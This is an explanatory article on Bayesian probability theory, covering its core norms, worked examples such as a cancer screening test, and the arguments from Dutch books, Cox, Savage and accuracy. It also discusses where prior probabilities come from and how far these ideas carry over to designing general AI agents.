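# Bayesian probability theory: its traditional assumptions, and what changes in designs for general AI

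## What is Bayesian probability theory, and how is it ordinarily used?

Bayesian probability theory treats probabilities as degrees of belief and gives rules for changing them when new evidence comes in. It is named after Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English minister. Its main rival is the frequentist view that a probability is how often something happens over a long run of repeated trials. Statisticians use Bayesian theory to draw conclusions from data, philosophers of science use it to explain how an observation can support a theory, and economists use it to analyse choices under uncertainty. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) adopted it from these older fields, partly as a tool for building programs and partly as a standard for what a perfectly rational machine would believe.

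### Credences and the two core norms

Philosophers call the strength of a belief a credence and express it as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80% confident that it will rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. Bayesian probability theory begins with a list of possibilities, exactly one of which is true, and a credence in each.

Most Bayesians accept two core norms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls Probabilism and the Principle of Conditionalization. Probabilism concerns credences at a single time. None may be negative, together they must sum to 1, and the credence in any statement must equal the sum of the credences in the possibilities where that statement is true. Conditionalization concerns change. A person who learns some evidence E, and nothing else, should drop to zero every possibility that E rules out and then multiply the remaining credences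 by a common factor so that they sum to 1 again. In symbols, the new credence in a hypothesis H is

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E), provided that P(E) is not zero.

P(H | E) means "the probability of H given E". Learning E rules out the possibilities in which E is false and raises the probabilities of the rest by the same factor, so someone who thought one remaining possibility was twice as probable as another still does. Philosophers defend two norms, that degrees of belief should follow the probability axioms and that they should be updated in this way, with arguments about bets that guarantee a loss and about the accuracy of beliefs.

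The prior is the set of credences a person holds before taking a piece of evidence into account, and the posterior is the set they hold afterwards. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed evidence given that hypothesis. The hypothesis class is the set of hypotheses with nonzero prior probability. A hypothesis outside the class starts at probability zero and stays there, because conditionalization only multiplies its probability by some factor.

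Bayes' theorem connects these quantities. For hypotheses H₁ to Hₙ, exactly one of which is true,

P(Hᵢ | E) = P(E | Hᵢ) × P(Hᵢ) / [P(E | H₁) × P(H₁) + … + P(E | Hₙ) × P(Hₙ)].

The posterior of a hypothesis is its likelihood times its prior, divided by the total probability of the evidence across all the hypotheses. Nobody disputes the mathematics. Kyburg (1993), in *The Scope of Bayesian Reasoning*, gives an example that every school accepts. An experimenter picks one of two urns with equal chances. One holds a white ball and a black ball, and the other holds a white ball and two black ones. If the experimenter draws a black ball, the probability that it came from the first urn is 3/7. A frequentist takes this to mean that 3/7 of the black draws in a long series of such experiments come from the first urn, while a Bayesian also applies the probability to this one draw. Even R. A. Fisher,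 the statistician who did most to displace Bayesian methods in the 1920s, allowed the calculation where exact prior knowledge exists. The disagreement is about problems where the prior isn't based on a known experiment.

### A medical test

*What are natural frequencies?* (Gigerenzer, 2011) describes a breast cancer screening programme in a region where 1% of women have the disease. A woman who has it tests positive with probability 90% (the test's sensitivity), and a woman who does not have it tests positive with probability 9% (the false positive rate). If a woman tests positive, how probable is it that she has breast cancer?

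The prior is 0.01 for cancer and 0.99 for no cancer, and the likelihoods of a positive result are 0.90 and 0.09. Bayes' theorem gives

0.01 × 0.90 / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) = 0.009 / 0.0981 ≈ 0.092.

The posterior is about 9%, which is easier to see by counting people. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 9 of those test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, about 89 also test positive. That makes 98 positive results, of which 9 are correct. When Gigerenzer put the question to 160 gynaecologists, 60% answered 80% to 90%, which is close to the sensitivity, and 19% answered 1%, which is the prior. After he taught them to count this way in a training session, 87% could do the calculation.

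The same calculation is quicker in odds. The prior odds of cancer are 1 to 99. A positive result is ten times as probable with cancer as without it (0.90 against 0.09), so the odds become 10 to 99. This posterior then serves as the new prior, so a second positive result would multiply the odds by ten again, to 100 to 99, or a probability of just over 50%. Alan Turing used the logarithms of such ratios in his wartime statistical work at Bletchley Park because they let him take in information piece by piece (Fienberg, 2006, *When Did Bayesian Inference Become “Bayesian”?*).

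### What the person supplied

The arithmetic takes one line. Most of the thinking came earlier, and a person did it.

In this example, the analyst chose two hypotheses, cancer and no cancer. A harmless condition that often causes a positive test result would be lumped into "no cancer" unless the analyst thought to list it separately.

The prior also came from a person's judgement. The 1% is a frequency in a population, and using it for this woman treats her as a typical member of that population. If her family history places her in a group where 10% have the disease, the same test result gives a posterior of about 53%. Kyburg gives the example of Tom, who is a miner and a Baptist. A miner's chance of surviving the year is 0.917, while the frequency of survival among Baptist miners is 0.950. Tom belongs to both groups, so someone has to decide which number applies to him. One traditional rule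 is to use the narrowest group for which statistics exist, but someone still has to choose which groups to look up.

The likelihoods came from earlier studies of other women, and the physician assumed that they hold for this clinic and machine. The calculation with two positive results also requires assuming that whatever caused an error in the first result would not cause one in the second.

Finally, the physician decided to trust the report. Conditionalization assigns zero probability to every possibility in which the result was not positive, so it treats the result as certain. If clerks swapped positive and negative in one result in twenty, a recorded positive would support a credence in cancer of only about 6%. The theorem can account for such errors, but only after someone has considered that they might occur.

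### Three traditional uses

The oldest use of Bayesian probability theory is statistical inference. In *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances*, Bayes asked what one can conclude about the unknown probability of an event from the number of times it has happened and failed. He imagined someone throwing a ball onto a level table and drawing a line through the place where it stops, then throwing a second ball many times and counting how often it lands on a given side of the line. The count is evidence about where the line is, and the prior is uniform because the first ball was equally likely to stop at any position. His friend Richard Price presented the essay to the Royal Society on 23 December 1763, and it was printed in 1764, according to *The True Title of Bayes’s Essay* (2013). Pierre-Simon Laplace, who did not know of the essay, gave a fuller solution in 1774 and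 argued for the uniform prior more explicitly. Their method, then called "inverse probability", dominated statistics until the frequentist methods of Fisher, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson replaced it in the first half of the twentieth century. The method revived in the 1950s, when the adjective "Bayesian" also came into general use. Fisher was the first to use the word in print, in 1950, to describe an approach he rejected.

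Modern statisticians give the person doing the analysis more to do than Bayes did. *Bayesian Workflow* (Gelman et al., 2020) divides the work into three steps: building a model, calculating the posterior, and checking and improving the model. It also recommends comparing several models to find out why some of them predict certain parts of the data badly. *Model checking*, a chapter of the textbook *Bayesian Data Analysis*, explains that checking is useful because it is hard to put everything one knows about a problem into a probability distribution. For example, if 400 of the 1,000 women in the screening programme tested positive instead of the expected 98, the formula would still return 9.2% for each of them, but a physician would suspect a fault and have the machine checked.

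Philosophers use the theory to analyse confirmation, the relation between a scientific hypothesis and the evidence for it. Einstein's general theory of relativity implies that the Sun bends light, and Arthur Eddington's expeditions observed the effect during the eclipse of 1919. When a hypothesis implies the evidence, its likelihood is 1, and Bayes' theorem gives it a new probability of P(H) / P(E). A physicist who began with a credence of 0.1 in the theory and 0.2 in the bending of light should have raised the first to 0.5. If the physicist had already given the bending a credence of 0.8, credence in the theory should have risen only to 0.125, which matches the common view that surprising predictions count for more. Harold Jeffreys and Dorothy Wrinch were already assessing scientific theories by degrees of reasonable belief in 1919, and Rudolf Carnap built a logic of induction on a related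 idea in 1950. The analysis is less decisive when the hypothesis does not imply the evidence. For example, the prior determines whether seeing a hundred black ravens should make someone more confident that the next will be black, and the two norms permit priors on which confidence falls. In 1958 the physicist Jaynes proposed a systematic rule for choosing priors, one of several that Bayesians still argue over.

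Decision theory combines a person's beliefs with their preferences. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is. An action's expected utility is the sum, over all the possibilities, of the credence in each times the utility of the action's outcome if that possibility is true. The rule is to choose the action with the highest expected utility. For the woman with the positive test, suppose that a biopsy does 1 unit of harm, that a missed cancer does 50, and that a biopsy never misses a cancer. Without the test, skipping the biopsy has an expected harm of 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, which is less than the biopsy's harm of 1, so she should skip it. After the positive result, the expected harm of skipping it rises to 0.092 × 50 = 4.6, so she should have the biopsy, although she probably does not have cancer. A person also has to supply the harms of 1 and 50.

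The link between belief and choice goes back to Bayes, who defined the probability of an event through the value of a prospect that depends on it. In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey developed this link into an account of subjective probability, and in a 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, he treated the laws of probability as a consistency condition on acting to maximize expected utility. In Italy in the 1930s, Bruno de Finetti showed that people with different priors come to agree under certain conditions as shared evidence accumulates. The American statistician Leonard Savage drew on de Finetti's work in his 1954 book, which derives the rule of maximizing expected utility from a set of axioms.

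### What "use in AI design" can mean

People who call an AI system Bayesian may have any of several claims in mind.

The most modest claim is that the system has a Bayesian component. A junk-mail filter, for example, can estimate the probability that a message is junk from the words in it, using the same calculation as the medical test. It gets the likelihoods by counting words in old mail. An engineer chooses the two hypotheses and the kind of evidence, and replaces the filter when it stops working.

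A theorist may instead use Bayesian theory to specify an ideal agent, a mathematical description of what a reasoner with unlimited computing power would believe and do. The best-known example is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which applies the two norms and a rule of maximizing expected reward to every environment that a computer program could generate. Nobody can run AIXI, but researchers use it to prove theorems and as an ideal for real designs to approximate.

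"Bayesian" can also describe how a trained system behaves. Engineers can train a neural network on large amounts of data without writing Bayes' theorem into it, and researchers can then test whether its answers shift with evidence by the amounts that conditionalization requires. The results may differ from one task to the next, and they can't be inferred from a theorem about AIXI or the success of a junk-mail filter.

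### Agents that act

The medical example involved only receiving evidence, but many AI designs are for agents, which are systems that also act. Theorists usually describe agents with a loop. At each step, the agent takes an action, and its environment, meaning everything outside the agent, returns an observation and a reward. The reward is a number that the agent is supposed to make as large as possible over time. The agent adds the action, observation and reward to its record of the past, then acts again.

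A Bayesian agent's hypotheses are possible environments. Each environment assigns a probability to the next observation and reward, given the history so far and the agent's action. After each step, the agent multiplies its credence in each environment by the probability that environment assigned to what happened, then rescales the credences so they sum to 1. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward, using reward in place of utility.

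In such a loop, the agent's choices affect what it learns. For example, an agent might choose repeatedly between two levers. It knows that the left one pays out 45% of the time. The right one pays out either 70% or 30% of the time, and the agent gives each possibility a credence of 0.5. The right lever's expected rate is therefore 50%, so the agent pulls it. If that pull doesn't pay out, the agent's credence in the 70% rate falls to 0.3 and the expected rate falls to 42%. An agent that looks only one step ahead then switches to the left lever for good, since pulling it reveals nothing about the right one. Even if the right lever's true rate is 70%, there is a 30% chance that the first pull fails and the agent abandons it. An agent that plans further ahead has a reason to try the right lever again, because the result could improve many later choices.

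A person also set up the two-lever problem, including the two possible rates and what a reward means, which is easy with only two levers. A general AI system can take on many kinds of problem without a person preparing each one, and it may run for long periods with nobody watching. No analyst is there to notice that a hypothesis is missing or a sensor has failed, or to discard the model and start again. The designers can settle some of these matters beforehand, but they cannot foresee every problem the system will meet, which leaves open who or what will do the rest of the analyst's work.

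## Why should beliefs follow the rules of probability, and do the arguments extend to machines?

Designers of a machine that has to do the analyst's work need a reason to think that the Bayesian rules are the right ones for it. Philosophers, physicists and economists have offered four main arguments for these rules, which start from betting, common sense, choice and accuracy. Most of these writers had people in mind, and a machine might not meet all the premises of each argument.

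### The Dutch book

A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone would accept one at a time but that together lose money whatever happens. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent has a credence of 0.75 in a statement A and 0.30 in its negation, so it pays $75 for a ticket worth $100 if A is true and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if A is false. The tickets cost $105 together and exactly one pays out, so the agent is certain to lose $5. Ramsey and de Finetti used bets like these to argue that credences should obey the probability axioms.

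David Lewis and Paul Teller extended the argument to conditionalization. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 in E and of 0.8 in H given E, but plans to move to only 0.6 in H if it learns E. A bookmaker sells the agent two tickets at prices the agent considers fair. The first costs $80 and pays $100 if H is true, with a refund if E is false. The second costs $10 and pays $20 if E is true. If E is false, the agent gets the $80 back but loses the $10. If E is true, the agent gains $10 on the second ticket, but the bookmaker buys back the first for $60, which the agent now considers fair, and the agent loses $20 on it. The agent therefore loses $10 whether E is true or false.

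Both versions of the Dutch book argument assume that credences determine the prices an agent will accept. This is doubtful for people, since someone who finds gambling stressful may be confident in A and still refuse a cheap bet on it. A designer can make it true of a machine by writing a rule that ties its choices to its credences. But a program that only prints weather forecasts makes no bets, and a cautious machine could have one price for buying a bet and a higher one for selling it. De Finetti himself allowed an agent to have no betting price, and so no credence, for some statements. The argument for conditionalization also assumes that the agent has a settled plan for changing its beliefs, which a bookmaker could discover and exploit. A system that learned its behaviour from data may have no such plan. To be safe from every Dutch book, an agent must also give credence 1 to every logical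 truth, but no computer can work out all of them.

Some philosophers object that losing money is a practical problem and doesn't show that the beliefs themselves are flawed. This objection matters less for a machine that makes thousands of connected decisions, because its inconsistencies can cause it real losses. The more serious problem is that neither this argument nor the other three determine which prior an agent should have. An agent with credences of 0.99 in A and 0.01 in its negation is safe from a Dutch book, and so is one with the numbers reversed.

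### Cox's theorem and Jaynes's robot

In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox tried to derive the rules of probability from common sense, without bets or long-run frequencies. He assumed that a reasoner has a number, Bel(V | U), for how strongly it believes V given U. He then required that belief in "not V" depend only on belief in V, and that belief in "V and W" depend only on belief in V and belief in W given V. In symbols, there must be functions S and F such that

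Bel(not V | U) = S(Bel(V | U))

Bel(V and W | U) = F(Bel(W | V and U), Bel(V | U)).

For ordinary probabilities, S(x) = 1 − x and F(x, y) = xy. Cox concluded that a reasoner who meets these requirements and some technical conditions is using probabilities, though perhaps on a different scale. For example, a program that stores the square of every probability would meet the requirements, because taking square roots recovers the probabilities.

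The main step concerns three statements joined by "and". A reasoner can combine the first two and then include the third, or combine the last two and then include the first. Both must give the same result, so F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z), which means that F is associative. Cox proved that if F is associative and smooth enough, it is multiplication on a suitable scale.

Jaynes turned this into a specification for a machine. In *Plausible reasoning*, the opening chapter of his textbook on probability, he imagines designing a robot that reasons from incomplete information. The robot should represent plausibility by real numbers and agree with common sense about whether evidence makes a claim more or less plausible. It should reach the same answer by every valid line of reasoning, use all the relevant evidence it has, and assign equal plausibilities whenever its states of knowledge are equivalent.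 Jaynes claimed that only one set of rules meets all these requirements.

Jaynes thought the designer had practically no choice but to use real numbers, because the robot must store each plausibility as a physical quantity such as a voltage. But a robot could store two voltages for each statement, a lower and an upper bound, so the hardware doesn't require a single number. Jaynes also believed that any consistent theory needs something equivalent to a single number, but that is a separate and disputed claim. The requirement to use all relevant evidence is also difficult for a real machine to meet, because it may have to answer before it has searched its whole memory.

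Jaynes (1990), in *Probability Theory as Logic*, applied Cox's theorem to the AI of his day. Many programs then attached a "confidence factor" from 0 to 100 to each statement. One program, GURU, offered seven rules for combining the factors of two statements into a factor for both together; popular choices included the smaller of the two, their product and their average. Jaynes's example was a patient who has a temperature above 101 and has been resting for an hour. Exercise raises body temperature, so confidence that both statements are true depends on how they are related. A rule that uses only the two separate factors can't account for this, whether or not Cox's theorem holds.

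Jaynes was less convincing about where hypotheses come from. When a critic complained that Bayesian methods don't create them, he replied that this was like criticizing a computer for not pushing its own buttons, since people have to tell the theory which problem to solve. That is a fair defense of a statistician's tool, but a general AI system would have to formulate many of its problems and hypotheses itself.

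The theorem also has a mathematical gap. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern showed in *A Counter Example to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (1999) that it fails when there are only finitely many possibilities. He constructed beliefs over a finite set that satisfy Cox's two requirements, with S(x) = 1 − x and a very smooth F, but cannot be rescaled into probabilities. This is possible because the argument about grouping three statements establishes that F is associative only for combinations of numbers that occur among the reasoner's beliefs. With finitely many possibilities, there are finitely many such combinations, and F need not be associative elsewhere.

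Snow (1998), in *On the Correctness and Reasonableness of Cox's Theorem for Finite Domains*, had replied to an earlier version of the paper that Cox explicitly assumed what the counterexample violates. Halpern (1999), in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, accepted the correction but thought it made matters worse. Common sense supports associativity for beliefs the reasoner holds, but Cox needs it for every number. Cox also needs a complicated equation for S to hold everywhere, which Halpern found hard to see as natural. Another repair adds enough irrelevant possibilities, such as coin tosses, to fill the gaps between the numbers. A third requires the same S and F to work across an unlimited family of problems. Every repaired version Halpern knew of excludes a reasoner with only finitely many grades of belief.

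All digital computers are reasoners of that kind. The practical effect is probably small for a program that uses ordinary 64-bit numbers, which can take more than a billion billion values between 0 and 1. It could be larger in a system that stores each belief in 8 bits and so has at most 256 degrees of belief. Either way, Cox's theorem does not prove that common sense requires every possible machine to use probability.

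### Savage's theorem

Savage started from choices instead of beliefs. In his theory, an act is anything that assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world, and an agent ranks acts by preference. Two of his axioms have caused most of the debate. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two acts. The sure-thing principle requires that the ranking of two acts depend only on the states in which their outcomes differ. Savage proved that an agent who satisfies all his axioms chooses as if it had a single probability distribution over the states and a utility for each outcome, and always took the act with the highest expected utility. The theorem describes only the agent's choices, so it does not show that the agent represents probabilities or utilities internally.

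Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, discuss Daniel Ellsberg's well-known challenge to these axioms. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone who dislikes unknown chances may prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, and also prefer a bet on "not red" to a bet on "not blue". The first preference makes sense only if the probability of blue is below 1/3, and the second only if it is above 1/3. No single distribution fits both preferences, and holding both violates the sure-thing principle.

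Gilboa and colleagues don't think violating Savage's axioms is always a mistake. They imagine a lecture called "Cydophines and Abordites" and ask for the probability that all cydophines are abordites. Someone who has never heard of either can satisfy the axioms with any number, but has no reason to choose one over another. A public health official has the same problem with a new vaccine that will prevent some deaths and cause others at unknown rates. The official could drop completeness and fall back on standard practice, or drop the sure-thing principle and choose the option with the best worst case. Gilboa and colleagues admit that neither course is perfectly rational, but they claim that inventing a number isn't either, because beliefs should be justified as well as consistent. For example, a person who starts with zero credence that smoking is harmful can keep it forever without breaking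 any of Savage's axioms.

Completeness is a demanding requirement for a machine that doesn't know how its actions work, because the machine must rank every conceivable act. To allow for every possible connection between actions and outcomes, each state has to specify what every action would lead to. With ten actions and two outcomes, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. An act in Savage's sense assigns an outcome to every state, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ conceivable acts, and the machine can perform only ten of them. A designer could supply a formula that ranks them all, but the obvious one is expected utility, which already contains the probabilities that the theorem was supposed to derive.

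### Small worlds and large worlds

Savage himself meant his theory only for what he called small worlds, which are problems limited enough for someone to list the states and acts in advance. The screening test is one, but running the hospital is too large a problem. In his 1954 book he contrasted two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". His theory follows the first, because the agent considers every state and act before choosing. Taken to the extreme, this would mean choosing a single plan now for the rest of one's life, with a response to everything that might happen. Savage called that ridiculous, and thought that even a picnic or a game of chess was too complicated to plan this way.

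In *Rational Decisions* (2009), the economist Ken Binmore took literally Savage's restriction of his theory to small worlds. In a small world, he argued, a careful person can imagine every body of evidence that might turn up, ask what they would believe after each, and adjust the answers until they are consistent. The prior summarizes those answers, so conditionalization only recovers beliefs the person has already worked out. In a large world, some evidence will be of a kind that nobody imagined, and a scientist who finds it may do better to rethink the whole problem than to stay consistent with a prior chosen without anticipating it. If Binmore is right, Savage's theorem gives no support to a Bayesian design for a machine that has to act in a large world.

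A defender of Bayesian methods can reply that nobody has to deal with the whole large world at once. Decision makers can build a simplified model, reason inside it as Bayesians, and replace it when it fails, as statisticians do in practice. Savage recommended something similar, though he could give no rule for choosing the small world and suspected that the choice was a matter of judgement and experience. This is a good defence when a person supplies the judgement. When a machine has to supply it, Savage's theorem covers the choice of model only if the machine has a complete list of the models it might use, and such a list would amount to another small world.

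### Accuracy

In 1998, the philosopher James Joyce proposed an argument that does not involve bets or choices. It treats a credence as an estimate of a truth value, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. One common measure of inaccuracy is the sum of the squared differences between each credence and the corresponding truth value. The agent with credences of 0.75 in A and 0.30 in its negation has an inaccuracy of 0.1525 if A is true and 1.0525 if A is false. Credences of 0.725 and 0.275, which sum to 1, have inaccuracies of 0.15125 and 1.05125. They are slightly more accurate in both cases, so the original credences are "accuracy-dominated". With this measure, every set of credences that breaks the probability axioms is dominated by some set that obeys them, and no set that obeys them is dominated.

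The result depends on the measure. If inaccuracy is the plain distance instead of its square, the agent's scores in the two cases add up to 2 whatever its credences are, so no set of credences dominates another. Defenders of the argument therefore have to explain why only some measures are legitimate.

The accuracy argument suits machines better than the Dutch book argument in one respect, because it applies even to a program that makes forecasts and never acts. Engineers also train many prediction systems with the kind of score the argument requires. But training lowers the average error over many examples, which doesn't ensure that a system's answers to related questions are consistent. Inconsistency may also matter less than other faults. In the example, making the credences consistent improves the score by 0.00125. If A is true, an agent with consistent credences of 0.1 in A and 0.9 in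 not-A scores 1.62, which is more than ten times as bad as the inconsistent agent's score.

### What the proofs leave to the modeller

Davis (2013), in *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory*, accepts the premises of such proofs for the sake of argument but concludes that they offer very little help to someone building an AI system. The proofs show that some probabilistic model fits a rational reasoner's judgements, but that model may be too big to use. A general model of k statements has 2ᵏ − 1 independent numbers, which is more than a billion for 30 statements. Useful models need far fewer because their designers assume that many of the statements are independent of each other, but the proofs don't guarantee that those assumptions hold.

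Davis gives the example of a job applicant who sits a ten-question exam with a pass mark of five. The employer hires 90% of those who pass and rejects 90% of those who fail. One programmer writes a rule that predicts a job offer for anyone with five or more correct answers, and it is right 90% of the time. Another draws a standard probabilistic network that connects all ten answers directly to the decision. This network has 1,024 numbers to estimate and needs about a million cases to learn them well. A network with hidden intermediate steps has only 84 numbers to estimate. A third probabilistic model takes the first programmer's rule and adds that it is right 90% of the time. Davis argues that this last model's accuracy comes entirely from the rule, although a Bayesian could cite the model as proof that probability handles the case.

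The proofs also provide no way to distinguish a sensible model from an absurd one. Davis imagines showing photographs of male Catholic priests to someone who doesn't know that all Catholic priests are men. A reasonable prior gives some probability to "all male" and some to "all female", and spreads the rest over the proportions in between. If those two possibilities get 0.1 each, eleven photographs raise the credence in "all male" to 0.6. A different prior treats each priest's sex as a separate coin toss, so that seeing one priest reveals nothing about the next. That would be silly for priests but about right for babies born in Brazil last year. Both priors obey the axioms, so choosing between them takes knowledge of the priesthood and of human birth. Davis knew of little research on how a reasoner uses such knowledge to pick a model. A larger model could include both priors and adjust their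 weights as evidence comes in, but someone would still have to think of the candidates and set their initial weights. Davis also notes the awkward consequence that the less a reasoner knows, the more complicated its model has to be.

He concedes that where a well-founded probabilistic model exists, the ordinary rules of probability will usually give better results than other ways of combining its numbers. If another method does better, the difference needs explaining, and the model probably has a fault.

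### Strong and weak Bayesianism

The blogger nostalgebraist distinguishes weak from strong Bayesianism. The weak view is that Bayesian methods are very often good tools. The strong view is that they are the one correct way to reason from evidence, and that any other method works only to the extent that it does the same thing.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the best-known defender of the strong view in AI. He accepts that nobody can compute the ideal answer, but says that whatever approximation people use instead, "both its failures and successes will be explainable in terms of Bayesian probability theory." He called Bayes' theorem "a kind of Second Law of Thermodynamics for cognition" in an interview with the journalist John Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. He doubts that the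 brain is literally a Bayesian machine, and compares the question to asking whether a Honda runs on a Carnot engine, the ideal heat engine of physics. It doesn't, but the same physical laws limit both engines.

Richard Ngo (2020), in *Against strong bayesianism*, doubts that people can learn much about real reasoning from the Bayesian ideal. He compares an ideal Bayesian that simulates every possible universe to a giant lookup table that lists the best action for every possible sequence of inputs over the next million years. The table would behave like a perfect agent, but nobody could learn how to think by studying it, because it does no thinking. Ngo also wrote a dialogue in which a literal-minded character tries to become more Bayesian. She asks whether she should consider every sceptical hypothesis, describe the whole universe in each one, and calculate her credences to many decimal places,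 and her Bayesian friend says no each time. Frequentists also give the advice that remains, such as starting from base rates and changing one's mind when the evidence changes.

Nostalgebraist objects that the Bayesian rules start from a complete list of hypotheses with all the logical connections between them filled in, which people don't have. Most people can see at once that if California is a US state in 2100, the United States still exists in 2100, and they can recognize countless other connections like this one, but they have never listed them all. Making the list takes time and memory, and a theorem about reasoners who already have it doesn't show whether making it is worthwhile for anyone else.

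Several readers of Ngo's post defended the ideal. One pointed out that scientists often learn about real systems by studying limits that no real system reaches, as when they treat a gas as having infinitely many particles. Another had worked on a large company's spelling checker, whose code many people had adjusted over the years. He saw that it was essentially multiplying a prior by a likelihood, and that two settings differed for no good reason. This led him to discover that the test data overlapped with the training data, and fixing the problem improved the program. This is only one person's account, but it describes the kind of help that Ngo doubted the ideal could give. Another commenter replied to the point about limits that each idealization has to be shown to be useful in practice. For example, the matrix multiplication methods that are fastest in the limit are too slow for matrices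 of any realistic size.

Yudkowsky's claim is strongest as a limit on what any design can achieve. If a hypothesis starts at one in a billion and the evidence is a thousand times more probable if it is true than if it is false, the justified credence is about one in a million, not 99%. A system that assigns 99% credence to such hypotheses and is reliably right must have had better evidence or a better starting point, whatever its design. The claim is much weaker as an explanation of successes and failures, because a Bayesian explanation is easy to find. Davis describes a person whose credence that all priests are male goes from 0.1 to 0.9 after one photograph, stays there after two, and falls back to 0.1 after three. He shows that these answers are Bayesian for someone who expects the experimenter to show two photographs if the claim is true and none if it is false.

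A further problem with using the ideal as a guide to design is that removing one error can make a reasoner worse if another error had been cancelling it out. Yudkowsky himself calls this the "Valley of Bad Rationality". Suppose a diagnostic program for the screening test starts with odds of cancer of 1 to 990, ten times too low, and wrongly counts each positive result twice. After one positive result it reaches the correct odds of 10 to 99, or about 9%. If an engineer corrects only the prior, the program becomes more Bayesian, but its estimate of the chance of cancer after one positive result rises to about 50%.

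## Where do prior probabilities come from?

Coherence alone does not make a reasoner learn from experience. Suppose three bird-watchers on an island see the same hundred ravens, all black, and each began with a credence of 1/2 that any given raven would be black. The first treats each raven's colour as a separate toss of a fair coin, so her credence that the next raven will be black is still 1/2. The second began by thinking every proportion of black ravens equally probable, and his credence is now 101/102, or about 99%. The third was certain that the island has 200 ravens and that exactly half are black, so her credence that the next new raven will be black has fallen to zero. All three obeyed the probability axioms and conditionalized correctly. A prior like the third would be sensible for the colours of cards dealt from a shuffled pack, since exactly half of them are red.

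The problem of the priors is the search for norms on prior probabilities beyond coherence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this problem also affects the choice between theories, because some coherent priors favour simpler theories and others don't. Subjective Bayesians hold that there are no further norms, so a person may start from any coherent prior. Objective Bayesians require at least that priors also avoid bias, which usually means spreading credence evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason to favour some of them.

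### Asking an expert

A subjective Bayesian can get a prior by asking someone who knows the subject, which is called elicitation. For example, an analyst might ask an engineer how often a new pump will fail to start and how much she trusts her guess. If she expects one failure in 100 starts and trusts this about as much as a record of 100 starts, the analyst can begin as though the pump had already failed once in 100 starts. Three failures in the first three real starts would then raise the expected failure rate from 1% to 4/103, or about 4%.

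Kass and Wasserman (1996), in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, observed that subjectivism had become the dominant philosophy of Bayesian statistics, yet most Bayesian analysts took their priors from formal rules. Eliciting a prior from a person's beliefs has to start afresh with each problem, and as of 1996 elicitation had little effect on practice.

### Indifference and the cube factory

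The oldest formal rule is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. It works well for a die with six similar faces. In other cases, the probabilities depend on how someone divides the possibilities. Kass and Wasserman repeat an example about life around the star Sirius. Life gets a probability of 1/2 if the possibilities are "life" and "no life", but 1/3 if they are "life", "planets but no life" and "no planets".

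The philosopher Bas van Fraassen illustrated the same problem with an imaginary factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. Schwarz's *Simplicity and indifference* compares two ways to calculate the probability that the next cube has a side of at most 1 cm. Spreading credence evenly over the side lengths gives 1/2. Spreading it evenly over the volumes gives 1/8, because the volumes run up to 8 cm³ and a cube with a 1 cm side has a volume of 1 cm³. A side of at most 1 cm and a volume of at most 1 cm³ are the same fact, so a coherent person can't accept both answers.

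Kass and Wasserman don't consider this a serious problem in practice, because scientists use their judgement to choose a division that suits the question. The principle recommends equal credences only for possibilities that the evidence supports equally, so the philosopher Roger White blames the contradiction on a false claim about equal support. This may rescue the principle, but anyone using it still has to find out which claim is false. *Probability and Inductive Logic* (Eagle, 2023) adds van Fraassen's objection that the principle was supposed to make up for missing information, and can't do so if people have to avoid using it whenever they can't tell which division is right.

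Some applications of the principle also prevent learning. Eagle considers a process that produces A or B nine times, with an unknown bias. Giving equal probability to all 512 possible sequences produces the first bird-watcher's prior, so after eight Bs the probability of a ninth is still 1/2. Carnap instead gave equal probability to each possible number of Bs, from zero to nine, and then split each number's probability equally among the sequences with that many Bs. With his method, the probability of a ninth B after eight Bs is 9/10.

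However, the predictions of Carnap's method depend on the vocabulary used to describe the evidence. In an example that Eagle adapts from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, a thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before 31 December 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Carnap's method predicts that emeralds first examined in 2031 will be green if it is applied to "green", but blue if it is applied to "grue". People reject the second prediction because they already know something about colours, and the method doesn't include that knowledge.

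### Jeffreys priors and changes of scale

In 1946 Jeffreys proposed a rule that gives equivalent priors however someone describes the unknown quantity. The prior density is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probability of the data changes as that quantity changes. For a coin with an unknown chance θ of heads, one toss has Fisher information 1/[θ(1 − θ)], so the Jeffreys prior is proportional to 1/√[θ(1 − θ)]. This prior gives more weight than a uniform prior to coins that nearly always land the same way. An analyst who applies the rule to the odds of heads instead of θ ends up with the same beliefs about the coin.

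To calculate the Fisher information, the analyst needs a model of how the data depend on the unknown quantity. Jeffreys's rule can also give strange results when there are several unknowns. In one standard problem, it implies that using 30 measurements to estimate ten averages leaves no more uncertainty about each average than using them to estimate one. Jeffreys found this unacceptable and changed the rule for such cases.

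He also changed his mind about what a prior is. In 1931 he wrote that a given body of evidence makes only one probability correct, and that anyone who assigns another is wrong. Kass and Wasserman show that by the 1950s he was comparing the choice of a prior to the choice of units of measurement, which scientists could settle by international agreement.

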